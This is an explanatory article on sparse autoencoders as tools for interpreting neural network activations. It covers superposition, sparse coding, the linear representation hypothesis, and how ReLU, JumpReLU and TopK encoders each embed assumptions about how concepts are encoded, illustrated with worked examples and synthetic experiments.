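# Sparse autoencoders as hypotheses about how neural networks encode concepts

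## Sparse coding, autoencoders and the linear representation hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few learned parts. Researchers use SAEs to find out which properties of the input a language or image model represents. They train the SAE, collect the inputs that activate each learned part, and look for what those inputs have in common. In the best-known example, described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026), one part of an SAE trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning that part up made the model more likely to write about the bridge.

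Choosing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) means guessing how the network under study stores concepts, and that guess may be right for some concepts but not others.

### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an image model cuts a picture into square patches. At each layer the network holds one vector of numbers per token or patch. That vector is the activation. A concept is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a weekday, a part of speech or a dog's ear. (Much of the literature says "feature", both for the concept and for the part of an SAE that responds to it.)

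In many layers, each entry of the activation is the output of one neuron, but interpreting these neurons one by one mostly fails. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. If a network gave concepts mutually perpendicular directions, it could store only m concepts in a space of m dimensions. Far more fit if the directions need only be nearly perpendicular. Each concept then spreads over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, the concepts interfere with one another, so when one is present, the readings for the others move slightly away from zero.

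Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts into two numbers and then recover all five. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored more than two, in directions that were no longer perpendicular. This works because rare concepts are seldom present together, and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, can remove the small amounts of interference that remain. In larger versions of the experiment, networks without the ReLU never stored more concepts than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

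Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues trained models so sparse that only one neuron fired at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found neurons that mixed concepts. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron.

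### Sparse coding

If activations are sums of concept directions, the task is to work back from the sums to the directions and their amounts. Vision science already had a method for this. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, assumed that a patch of a photograph is a weighted sum of small image patterns, and searched for a set of patterns such that each patch needs only a few. In the notation of the SAE literature, with x for the input vector,

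x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_p d_p = Dz

The vectors dᵢ are the atoms, the full set D is the dictionary, and the list of weights z is the code. Sparse coding looks for the D and z that make this cost small:

‖x − Dz‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows as activity spreads over more entries of the code, and λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, including the sum of absolute values (now usually called the L1 penalty), and got similar results.

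Learning alternates between two steps. For each image, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and finds the code with the lowest loss. Then it adjusts the atoms slightly to reduce the average loss over many images. When the algorithm was applied to 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs, its 192 atoms stabilized after about 400,000 image presentations. Most of them looked like short edges with a specific position, angle and scale, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. The two researchers also tested the algorithm on artificial images composed from patterns they had chosen, including overlapping ones, and it recovered those patterns.

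The dictionary may be overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the input has dimensions. Infinitely many codes then reproduce the same input, and the penalty determines which one is used. Olshausen and Field (1997) observed in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that the penalty brings in only the atoms needed to represent a given input, so the map from input to code is no longer purely linear.

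Sparsity makes it possible to recover a long code from a short vector, and the theory of compressed sensing gives the condition. Suppose that at most K of N concepts are present and the vector has M entries. According to *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024), recovery succeeds with high probability once M exceeds a threshold of order K log(N/K), provided the dictionary is well behaved. For a fixed K, the required M grows only logarithmically with N, so a modest layer could hold a great many concepts.

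The cost function can also be read as a set of probabilistic assumptions. Olshausen and Field mention this reading, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) derives it in full. Assume that an activation x is Dz plus Gaussian noise, and that the prior probability of a code z is proportional to exp(−λS(z)). By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the probability of z given x is then the squared error, scaled by the noise, plus λS(z), plus a constant. Minimising the cost therefore yields the most probable code given x, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. On this reading, the penalty is an assumption about the data-generating process, meaning how concepts produce activations. An L1 penalty, for instance, corresponds to assuming that concepts are mostly absent and occur independently of one another.

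### From a search to a single encoder pass

Sparse coding solves a fresh optimisation problem for every input. Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion activations to decompose. An SAE avoids the search by learning a formula that gives the code directly:

z = g(Wᵀ(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset c from the activation, takes the dot product with one weight vector per latent (a latent is a single entry of the code), adds a bias, and applies a function g that sets most of the results to zero. In the basic SAE, g is the ReLU. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each atom by its latent and adds up the results. Training adjusts W, D and the biases together to lower the same loss as before, the squared error between x and x̂ plus λ times the sum of the latents. Implementations usually keep each atom at length one, since otherwise training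 could shrink the penalty just by making the atoms longer and the latents smaller.

Speed was one reason for the replacement. Bricken and colleagues were also concerned that a full sparse-coding solver might be too strong. Exact sparse recovery is computationally hard, and the network itself is certainly not doing it, so a powerful solver might find concepts that the network's later layers cannot extract, though they had not measured whether this happens. An SAE's encoder has roughly the power of one such layer.

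A small example shows the parts at work. Let activations have four numbers, and let the dictionary have five atoms: the four axes (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), and a fifth atom (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), also of length one. The first concept is present in the amount 3 and the fifth in the amount 2, so the activation is

3 · (1, 0, 0, 0) + 2 · (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (4, 1, 1, 1)

All four neurons are active, and you can't tell from the activation alone that two concepts produced it. The codes (4, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 0, 2) both rebuild the activation exactly, the first with four latents and the second with two. The L1 penalty selects the second code because its entries sum to 5, while those of the first sum to 7.

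Now take an encoder whose weight vectors equal the atoms, with the offset c at zero. Its dot products are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 3.5, all too high because the fifth atom overlaps with the other four. Adding biases of −1 to the first four latents and −1.5 to the fifth, then applying the ReLU, gives the right code of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 2. But the biases stay the same for every input. If the first concept occurs alone, the activation is (3, 0, 0, 0) and the encoder outputs 2 for that concept instead of 3. A search would have found 3. O'Neill and colleagues study the loss from replacing the search with an encoder, known as the amortisation gap.

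### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim about networks that stands behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). For years people used the phrase loosely. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, gave it a formal statement, which they call their own interpretation of what Elhage and colleagues had proposed. An activation x of m numbers satisfies the LRH if x = Dz for some dictionary of p atoms of length one and some code z, under three conditions:

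- Overcompleteness: p is much larger than m.
- Quasi-orthogonality: the dot product of any two different atoms is at most ε in absolute value, for some small ε.
- Sparsity: at most k entries of z differ from zero, where k is much smaller than p.

Each condition motivates a part of the SAE. Overcompleteness explains why the code is longer than the activation; Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. Sparsity motivates the penalty, or a function g that limits the number of active latents. Quasi-orthogonality justifies the encoder. If atoms barely overlap, one dot product measures how much of a concept is present, and a bias can offset the small contributions from other atoms. In the example above, the fifth atom has a dot product of 0.5 with each of the others, so the corrections had to be large, whereas two random directions in a thousand-dimensional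 space typically have a dot product of about 0.03. The decoder's form comes from the equation x = Dz.

Costa and colleagues stress that the conditions depend on one another. A network can have many more concepts than dimensions and still read each of them with a dot product only if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few concepts are present at once. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into m dimensions grows exponentially with m. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims often combined in the LRH: that concepts add up linearly in the activation, and that a linear operation can recover them. Even when both hold, the number of concepts a layer can store is exponential in the number of neurons. The distinction matters for SAEs because the decoder depends on the first claim and the encoder on the second, and a network could satisfy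 one without the other.

Whether real networks satisfy the LRH depends on the version of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, including weekdays, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute, since a failure for one concept, layer or model is little evidence about others. Even in a single case, the result can depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier used to distinguish black pieces from white ones in the activations reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 99 percent when used to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

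Much of the literature does not test the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of the papers they classified assume the LRH to justify using a linear tool such as an SAE.

### Measuring an SAE

Three measures recur in the experiments on SAEs. L0 is the number of latents above zero on an input, usually averaged over many inputs; the code (3, 0, 0, 0, 2) has an L0 of 2. Variance explained, or R², compares the reconstruction error with the error of a trivial guess, the average activation:

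R² = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − average x‖²)

An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) generally raises R², so comparing SAEs by R² makes sense only when their L0 is similar.

The F1 score measures how well a single latent detects a single concept. Precision is the share of inputs activating the latent that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the latent. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). For example, a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of about 0.62. A latent scores 1 only if it activates on every input that contains the concept and on no others.

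Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the latent, a precision of 0.81. Precision depends on the activation threshold, since it was 25 percent where the latent was barely active and 98 percent where it was strongly active. Recall was worse, because the latent stayed off on the common prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another latent fired instead. Unlike R², F1 also requires someone to name the concept and label the inputs beforehand, and no such labels exist for most of what a language model represents.

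This makes R² a convenient measure, but a high value does not show that an SAE has found the right atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and L0. When some concepts were common and most were rare, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The activations were built as sparse sums of directions, so a wrong assumption about their structure cannot be the main reason the SAEs failed.

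Real networks come with no list of true directions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states the usual expectation that an SAE's dictionary should converge towards a nearly orthogonal set of interpretable directions, if one exists. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some theoretical support by proving that a sparse system of directions, where one exists and the space it describes is rich enough, is "rigid" when compared with competing dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are really composed of such parts or whether the parts are a convenient description, but they did find one sign of something real. SAEs on two networks trained from different random starts each had an Arabic-script latent, and the activity of the two latents correlated at 0.91.

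That agreement is good evidence that the result was not a fluke of one training run. It is weaker evidence about how the networks store the concept, because both SAEs had the same design and could describe an activation only as a sum of directions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) take this concern furthest, arguing that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". If they are right, a tidy list of directions may show how the network stores its concepts, or it may be the only kind of result the SAE could have returned.

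## How an encoder and a decoder each imply an assumption about concepts

Hindupur and colleagues base their claim that an SAE limits what researchers can find mainly on the encoder. The decoder implies a separate assumption about how concepts combine, which is easier to derive than the encoder's.

### The decoder: concepts add up

The MAP reading of the training loss, which Mencattini and colleagues derive, amounts to a recipe for producing activations. Leaving aside the fixed offset, it has three steps:

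1. Draw a code z, where the probability of each code is proportional to exp(−λS(z)).
2. Multiply each atom by its entry in the code and add up the results, which gives Dz.
3. Add Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction.

Under this recipe, the most probable code is the one with the lowest sparse coding cost, and the penalty has more weight when the activations are noisier. The derivation covers only the code and takes the dictionary as given.

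In step 2, each concept contributes one fixed direction, scaled by its amount, whatever other concepts are present. This is the assumption about how concepts combine. Suppose instead that a network represented "not happy" by rotating its direction for "happy", and "not tall" by rotating its direction for "tall". Adding one "not" atom could not produce both results, so the SAE would need a separate atom for each negated concept.

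Changing the penalty changes step 1 but not step 2. For example, *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a penalty summed token by token treats the concepts at different tokens as unrelated. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) derives a penalty that switches atoms on and off in groups. It describes any featurizer (a method that decomposes activations into interpretable parts) as "a hypothesis about the data-generating process".

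### Reading the recipe backwards

Specialists in signal processing dispute how much of this hypothesis a researcher accepts by choosing a loss. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, call it a misconception to infer a belief about the data from the form of the loss. In step 1, the L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which is a poor model of sparse concepts. A number drawn from this prior is practically never zero, and a long list of such numbers is very unlikely to be close to a sparse list. People choose the L1 penalty because the codes that minimise the loss contain many zeros, even though codes drawn from the prior would not.

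The loss also does not single out one prior. A statistician might report the average of all possible codes, weighted by their probability, instead of the most probable code. Gribonval and Nikolova explain that, for signals with added Gaussian noise, this average minimises the squared error plus some penalty, whatever the prior. Unless the prior is Gaussian, that penalty differs from the one the MAP reading would pair with the same prior.

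Astronomers had a similar argument about using an L1 penalty to fill gaps in maps of the cosmic microwave background. Cosmologists objected that the penalty seemed to assume a Laplace distribution, whereas standard theory has a Gaussian one. Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2013) answered in *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* with the example of compressed sensing, where an L1 penalty can recover sparse signals exactly even though the Laplace prior is wrong for them.

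These objections make it harder to infer from the penalty how often concepts occur and in what amounts. They don't affect the additive assumption, because the loss contains the sum Dz under every statistical interpretation. Some criticisms of the penalty also still hold. For example, Mencattini and colleagues show that shuffling an image's patches together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged, which follows from the formula without assuming a prior.

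A good reconstruction is still weak evidence that concepts add. A large dictionary can imitate other arrangements by using many atoms for one concept.

### The encoder: projections and receptive fields

The encoder first computes one number per latent, v = Wᵀ(x − c) + b. These numbers are the pre-activations, and the function g turns them into the code. Hindupur and colleagues observed that in several common SAEs g is a projection. It replaces v with the nearest point in some set Q of permitted codes:

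g(v) = the q in Q that minimises ‖q − v‖²

For the ReLU, Q contains every code without negative entries. The code in Q nearest to v keeps v's positive entries and sets its negative ones to zero, as a ReLU does. TopK, another common choice, keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Its Q contains the codes with no negative entries and at most k positive ones. Zeros arise because the code in Q nearest to a point outside Q lies on the boundary of Q, where some entries are zero.

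The choice of Q affects which activations switch a latent on. A latent's receptive field, a term borrowed from neuroscience, is the set of activations x for which the latent is above zero. A ReLU acts on each pre-activation separately, so latent i is on exactly when wᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ > 0, where wᵢ is its weight vector. Its receptive field is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold θ and passes larger values unchanged, also gives half-spaces, because the threshold only moves the boundary.

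With TopK, a latent is on only when its pre-activation is among the k largest. If the biases b are zero, moving x twice as far from the offset c in the same direction doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order the same, so only the direction from c determines which latents are on. The receptive fields are then wedges that meet at c.

A monosemantic latent is on for one concept and no other, so its receptive field must contain the activations that have the concept and exclude those that lack it. If receptive fields are half-spaces, a flat boundary must separate the concept's activations from all others. If they are wedges, the concept's activations must differ from the others in direction. The concept's activations don't have to fill the receptive field, since regions where no activations occur make no difference.

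A one-dimensional example shows limits that training can't remove. Three concepts lie at −3, 1 and 3 on a line, and only one is present at a time. A ReLU latent is on either above or below some point, so it can isolate the concept at −3 or the one at 3, but not the one at 1. A TopK latent with its offset at zero can't separate 1 from 3, because both lie in the same direction. Moving the offset to 2 separates those two but groups 1 with −3.

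*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the bounds set by Q. The example doesn't support this, because a ReLU latent that is on above zero activates for both the concept at 1 and the concept at 3. The argument implies that latents will mix concepts, which is a milder failure than never activating for one.

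### Two-level optimisation and duality

Hindupur and colleagues put the two halves of the SAE together as a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation:

- Outer level: minimise the sum over activations of ‖x − Dz‖² + λS(z).
- Inner level: for each x, the code z must be the point in Q nearest to v.

The outer level is ordinary sparse coding, and the inner level restricts the codes that the outer level can use. The outer level measures how close a reconstruction is to the activation, while the inner level measures how close a code is to the pre-activations, without using the decoder.

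The five-atom example from the previous section shows the difference. The activation (4, 1, 1, 1) had dot products of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 3.5 with the atoms. If these are the pre-activations, TopK with k = 2 returns (4, 0, 0, 0, 3.5). This code uses the right two latents, but the decoder turns it into (5.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75). The code (3, 0, 0, 0, 2) would have rebuilt the activation exactly. Training can adjust W to reduce such errors, but the encoder is still limited to a linear map followed by a projection.

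Hindupur and colleagues call the link between architecture and data a duality because researchers can reason from either one to the other. Given an SAE, they can work out Q, then the receptive fields, and then how concepts would have to be arranged for the latents to be monosemantic. If they already know how the concepts are arranged, they can look for an encoder with suitable receptive fields, which is how Hindupur and colleagues designed their own SAE.

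### Deriving the encoder from sparse coding

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, reach the same encoders from a different starting point. They begin with the sparse coding problem for a fixed dictionary, which is to find the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz − c‖² + λS(z)

The proximal gradient method solves such problems by alternating two moves. It shifts z in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, and then applies a proximal operator, which finds a point close to the result but with a low penalty:

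prox(u) = the z that minimises ½‖z − u‖² + λS(z)

Normally one repeats the two moves until z settles. Zhu and colleagues start at z = 0 and take a single step of size 1. At z = 0 the squared error falls fastest in the direction Dᵀ(x − c), so the step gives

z = prox(Dᵀ(x − c))

This already has the form of an encoder. If we learn the weights and biases in training instead of copying them from the dictionary, we get the SAE, with the proximal operator in the place of g.

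The penalty then determines the nonlinearity. Zhu and colleagues work through three penalties, which all also forbid negative entries. The L1 penalty turns an entry u into u − λ, or into zero if u is smaller than λ. This is a shifted ReLU, and the bias can absorb the shift.

If the penalty adds λ for each active latent, whatever its size, then keeping an entry u adds λ, while setting it to zero adds u²/2 to the squared term. For positive u, keeping it gives the lower total once u exceeds √(2λ), and it then passes through unchanged. This is JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). A penalty that is infinite for codes with more than k active latents, and zero for all others, gives TopK.

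Both derivations treat TopK identically, because a penalty of zero inside Q and infinity outside makes the proximal operator a projection onto Q. They also agree on the ReLU, apart from the shift. JumpReLU is where they differ. For Zhu and colleagues it is a single proximal operator like the other two. Hindupur and colleagues write it as a sum of two parts:

JumpReLU(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θ · step(v − θ)

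The step function is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. If ½ is first added to each input, it is a projection onto the corners of a cube. The ReLU is also a projection, but their sum, JumpReLU, is not. With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU can output only zero or values from 0.5 upwards. A projection would map 0.4 to the nearest of these, which is 0.5, but JumpReLU maps it to 0.

The two groups therefore classify JumpReLU differently. Zhu and colleagues group it with TopK because both limit the number of active latents, and they use this to explain why both had outperformed the ReLU in earlier work. Hindupur and colleagues group it with the ReLU because both have half-space receptive fields. These classifications are compatible because a receptive field describes only which inputs activate a latent, while the penalty also affects the latent's value on those inputs.

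### One vector through three nonlinearities

The table gives the codes for the pre-activations v = (0.9, 0.6, 0.2, −0.8), and for v halved and v tripled, with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 and a TopK limit of k = 2. If the biases b are zero, halving or tripling v corresponds to halving or tripling the activation's distance from the offset while keeping its direction the same.

| Nonlinearity | Code for v | Code for v halved | Code for v tripled |
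|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0) | (0.45, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | (2.7, 1.8, 0.6, 0) |
| JumpReLU | (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (2.7, 1.8, 0.6, 0) |
| TopK | (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0.45, 0.3, 0, 0) | (2.7, 1.8, 0, 0) |

JumpReLU and TopK give the same code for v, for different reasons. In Hindupur and colleagues' version of JumpReLU, the shifted ReLU contributes (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0) and the step contributes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). In Zhu and colleagues' version, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 0.125 for each active latent. Dropping the first, second or third entry would add an error of 0.405, 0.18 or 0.02, respectively. Only the third error is smaller than the penalty, so of these entries only the third is worth dropping. TopK keeps the two largest entries without comparing errors to a penalty.

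As the input activation grows without changing direction, TopK keeps the same two latents active, while JumpReLU goes from none to two to three. Anyone who reads the active latents as a list of the concepts present would therefore get different answers from the two designs.

All three nonlinearities also discard −0.8, the second-largest entry in absolute value, because each Q excludes negative entries. Zhu and colleagues treat this exclusion as a separate assumption, that a concept cannot be present in a negative amount.

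### One latent per concept, one concept at a time

The argument from receptive fields applies only to single latents. In the example with concepts at −3, 1 and 3, no ReLU latent isolates the middle one, but two latents together can. If latent A outputs ReLU(x) and latent B outputs ReLU(x − 2), then for the three concepts in order, A is 0, 1 and 3, and B is 0, 0 and 1. The combination A − 3B is then 0, 1 and 0, so a linear classifier applied to the code detects the middle concept perfectly. The code still contains the concept, but spread over two latents, which is a problem for researchers who interpret latents one by one, as most do.

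Hindupur and colleagues also list as a limitation their focus on mutually exclusive concepts, where the presence of one rules out the others. Under the LRH, by contrast, several concepts are present at once and their directions add. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions. The first has an amount of at least 1 whenever it is present, and the second can have any amount. All activations with the first concept then lie at 1 or beyond along its direction, and all activations without it lie at 0. A half-space separates the two groups perfectly, however much of the second concept is present. A small receptive field around one typical activation would miss most of the activations with the first concept.

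So a flat boundary can follow from the decoder's assumption alone when concepts are additive and their directions are nearly perpendicular, but it is an extra condition that may not hold when concepts are mutually exclusive. Hindupur and colleagues say their argument also covers overlapping concepts, although the pattern of latents that are active together may differ. Their experiments provide little evidence about that case.

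### The encoder as a shortcut

One can also deny that the encoder implies anything about concepts. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes sparse coding as having parameters only in the decoder, with the encoder being the search for the best code. On this view, the decoder and the penalty make up the whole hypothesis, and the SAE's encoder only approximates the search. The amortisation gap measures the error in this approximation.

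Fel and colleagues treat encoders this way. They pair one form of linear decoder with three different encoders and present these as alternative approximations to the same objective, which is too hard to solve exactly. But they avoid the ReLU because it would restrict each group of atoms to positive amounts, which their model of the data doesn't require.

An exact search also gives each latent a receptive field, determined by the dictionary and the penalty. In the five-atom example, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a dot product of 2 with the fifth atom. A search with a small L1 penalty leaves the fifth latent off for the first activation, because the first atom accounts for it completely, and turns it on for the second. Statisticians call this explaining away, and *Representation Learning* (2012) cites sparse coding as an excellent example of it. The decoder's hypothesis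 therefore already predicts where each latent should be on, and encoders can differ in how well they match that prediction.

Whether the encoder reflects an assumption about the network depends on why the researcher chose it. Someone who wanted only speed need not assume that flat boundaries separate concepts, and should be willing to use a better solver. Bricken and colleagues also wanted the encoder to be no stronger than one of the network's own layers, so their choice does reflect a belief that the network can read its concepts in one step. In either case, a latent cannot isolate a concept that its encoder cannot separate from the others.

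### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can, in general, disentangle data without making assumptions. Disentangling data means recovering the separate factors behind it, such as the position and the content of objects in pictures. In a disentangled representation, changing one factor changes one entry.

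The theorem applies to two or more factors that vary independently. There are infinitely many reversible ways to mix such factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, but the new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the old. In the simplest case, z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, and so are the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The theorem also covers other distributions, including uniform ones, for which a simple rotation would not work.

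Two different processes can generate the same pictures with the same frequencies. The first samples the original factors and turns them into a picture. The second samples the mixed factors, undoes the mixing, and turns the result into a picture in the same way. A method that has only the pictures cannot distinguish the two processes, so whatever representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors.

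Locatello and colleagues proved this for independent factors and expect a similar result for dependent ones. They leave open whether the task is possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method must favour certain solutions, and those solutions must be correct for the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

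Reconstruction error leaves a similar ambiguity in an SAE. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 0) has the code (3, 0). If both atoms are rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the code (2.12, 2.12) reconstructs the activation just as well. The L1 penalty favours the first dictionary because its code sums to 3, while the second sums to 4.24. This preference helps to find the network's concepts if they are sparse. But the penalty still favours one dictionary over the other if they aren't, and we can't detect the false assumption from the reconstruction error.

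The theorem shows that some assumption is necessary, but it doesn't support any particular one, such as flat boundaries or a fixed k. Hindupur and colleagues see their work as specifying those assumptions for SAEs. They also suggest following disentanglement researchers, who went on to use extra information, such as several views of one image or consecutive frames of a video. For SAEs, the equivalent could be correlations between tokens in a sentence or the similarity between a network's activations at successive layers.

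## ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK: flat boundaries and a fixed number of concepts

ReLU and JumpReLU encoders assume that flat boundaries separate concepts, while TopK assumes that concepts differ in direction. TopK also activates the same number of latents for every input. Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial data in which they chose the location of each concept.

### What a half-space can isolate

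The boundary of a ReLU latent's half-space is perpendicular to the weight vector wᵢ and lies a distance −bᵢ/‖wᵢ‖ from the offset c, measured in the direction of wᵢ. Training can turn the boundary by changing wᵢ and shift it by changing bᵢ, but the boundary stays flat. With JumpReLU, the distance is (θᵢ − bᵢ)/‖wᵢ‖, where θᵢ is the latent's threshold.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single ReLU latent can separate a concept if and only if the convex hull of the concept's activations does not touch the convex hull of all the other activations. In a plane, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A concept can fail this condition without overlapping any other concept, for example when the others surround it.

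The condition is weaker when several latents are read together. If a concept counts as present only when all of them are on, the convex hull of its activations must contain no activations of other concepts, but they may surround it. In the earlier example with concepts at −3, 1 and 3 on a line, the latents ReLU(x) and ReLU(2 − x) are both on only for the concept at 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable latents exist in such cases, but training may not find them.

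### Why TopK latents have cones

The TopK encoder that Hindupur and colleagues analyse has an offset c but no biases b. Latent i then outranks latent j when

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · (x − c) > 0

The inputs for which one latent outranks another form a half-space whose boundary passes through c. For a particular set of k latents to be the active ones, each must outrank each of the other N − k, where N is the total number of latents. That makes k(N − k) conditions. Since only the direction from c affects the ranking, the region where all these conditions hold is a cone with its tip at c.

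A latent can belong to many sets of k active latents, so its receptive field is a union of such cones. Zhang and colleagues note that this union need not be convex and can consist of several pieces. If the encoder has biases, the right-hand side of the condition becomes bⱼ − bᵢ instead of zero. The boundaries then no longer all pass through c, so whether a latent is active depends on the distance from c as well as the direction.

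In a plane, k also determines how wide the receptive fields are. If six weight vectors of equal length are spaced 60 degrees apart, then with k = 1 each latent is on in a wedge of 60 degrees. With k = 2, two latents must be on in every direction, so each wedge widens to 120 degrees. A larger k lets the SAE use more latents per input but makes each latent less selective about direction.

Most TopK implementations apply a ReLU before ranking the pre-activations, so an input activates exactly k latents if at least k pre-activations are positive, and fewer otherwise.

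### Six clusters in a plane

To test separability, Hindupur and colleagues generated six round clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for one concept. The clusters lay 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternately at distances of 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The three far clusters form a triangle around the three near ones, so a straight line can separate any far cluster from the other five, but not a near one.

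Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 latents on 700,000 points per cluster, at a range of sparsity levels, and identified the latents with the highest F1 for each concept. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 for a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for a near one. TopK did about equally well on both and somewhat poorly overall, although its best latent captured the far cluster quite well. SpaDE, which they designed to avoid these limits, reached an F1 of 1 on both.

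Flat boundaries explain why ReLU and JumpReLU could not reach an F1 of 1 on the near cluster, but not why they stopped at 0.5. A line can cut off a near cluster together with just one of its far neighbours. A latent with that boundary has a precision of about one half and a recall of about 1, which gives an F1 of two thirds. If the boundary takes in both far neighbours, precision falls to one third and F1 to the observed 0.5. The gap between two thirds and 0.5 therefore probably comes from training. Two latents that each take in the near cluster and a different far neighbour would together identify the near cluster almost perfectly.

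The shape of TopK's receptive fields can't explain its result either, because all six clusters lie in different directions from the origin and a wedge could isolate each one. Hindupur and colleagues found that TopK had a much lower reconstruction error than the other designs when many latents were active, which they attribute to TopK using just two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data. Two axes describe points in a plane efficiently, but a latent that is active for all six clusters has an F1 of only 0.29 for any one of them.

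### Clusters of different dimension

A second experiment tested the effect of fixing the number of latents active for each input. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space. The points varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions, depending on the cluster. The larger sets of directions contained the smaller ones, and every cluster had the same total variance. The researchers measured the normalised error (1 − R²) of SAEs with 512 latents separately for each cluster.

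TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster. Its error fell below 20 percent only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so the 6-dimensional cluster needed k = 8. A k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster would give the 6-dimensional one far more latents than it needs. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for larger clusters, and their error stayed below 20 percent on nearly all clusters across the settings tried. But at their densest settings, latents for different clusters often fired together.

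Hindupur and colleagues located TopK's threshold only roughly, because they doubled k from one run to the next. For the largest cluster, they found that 64 latents were too few and 128 were enough.

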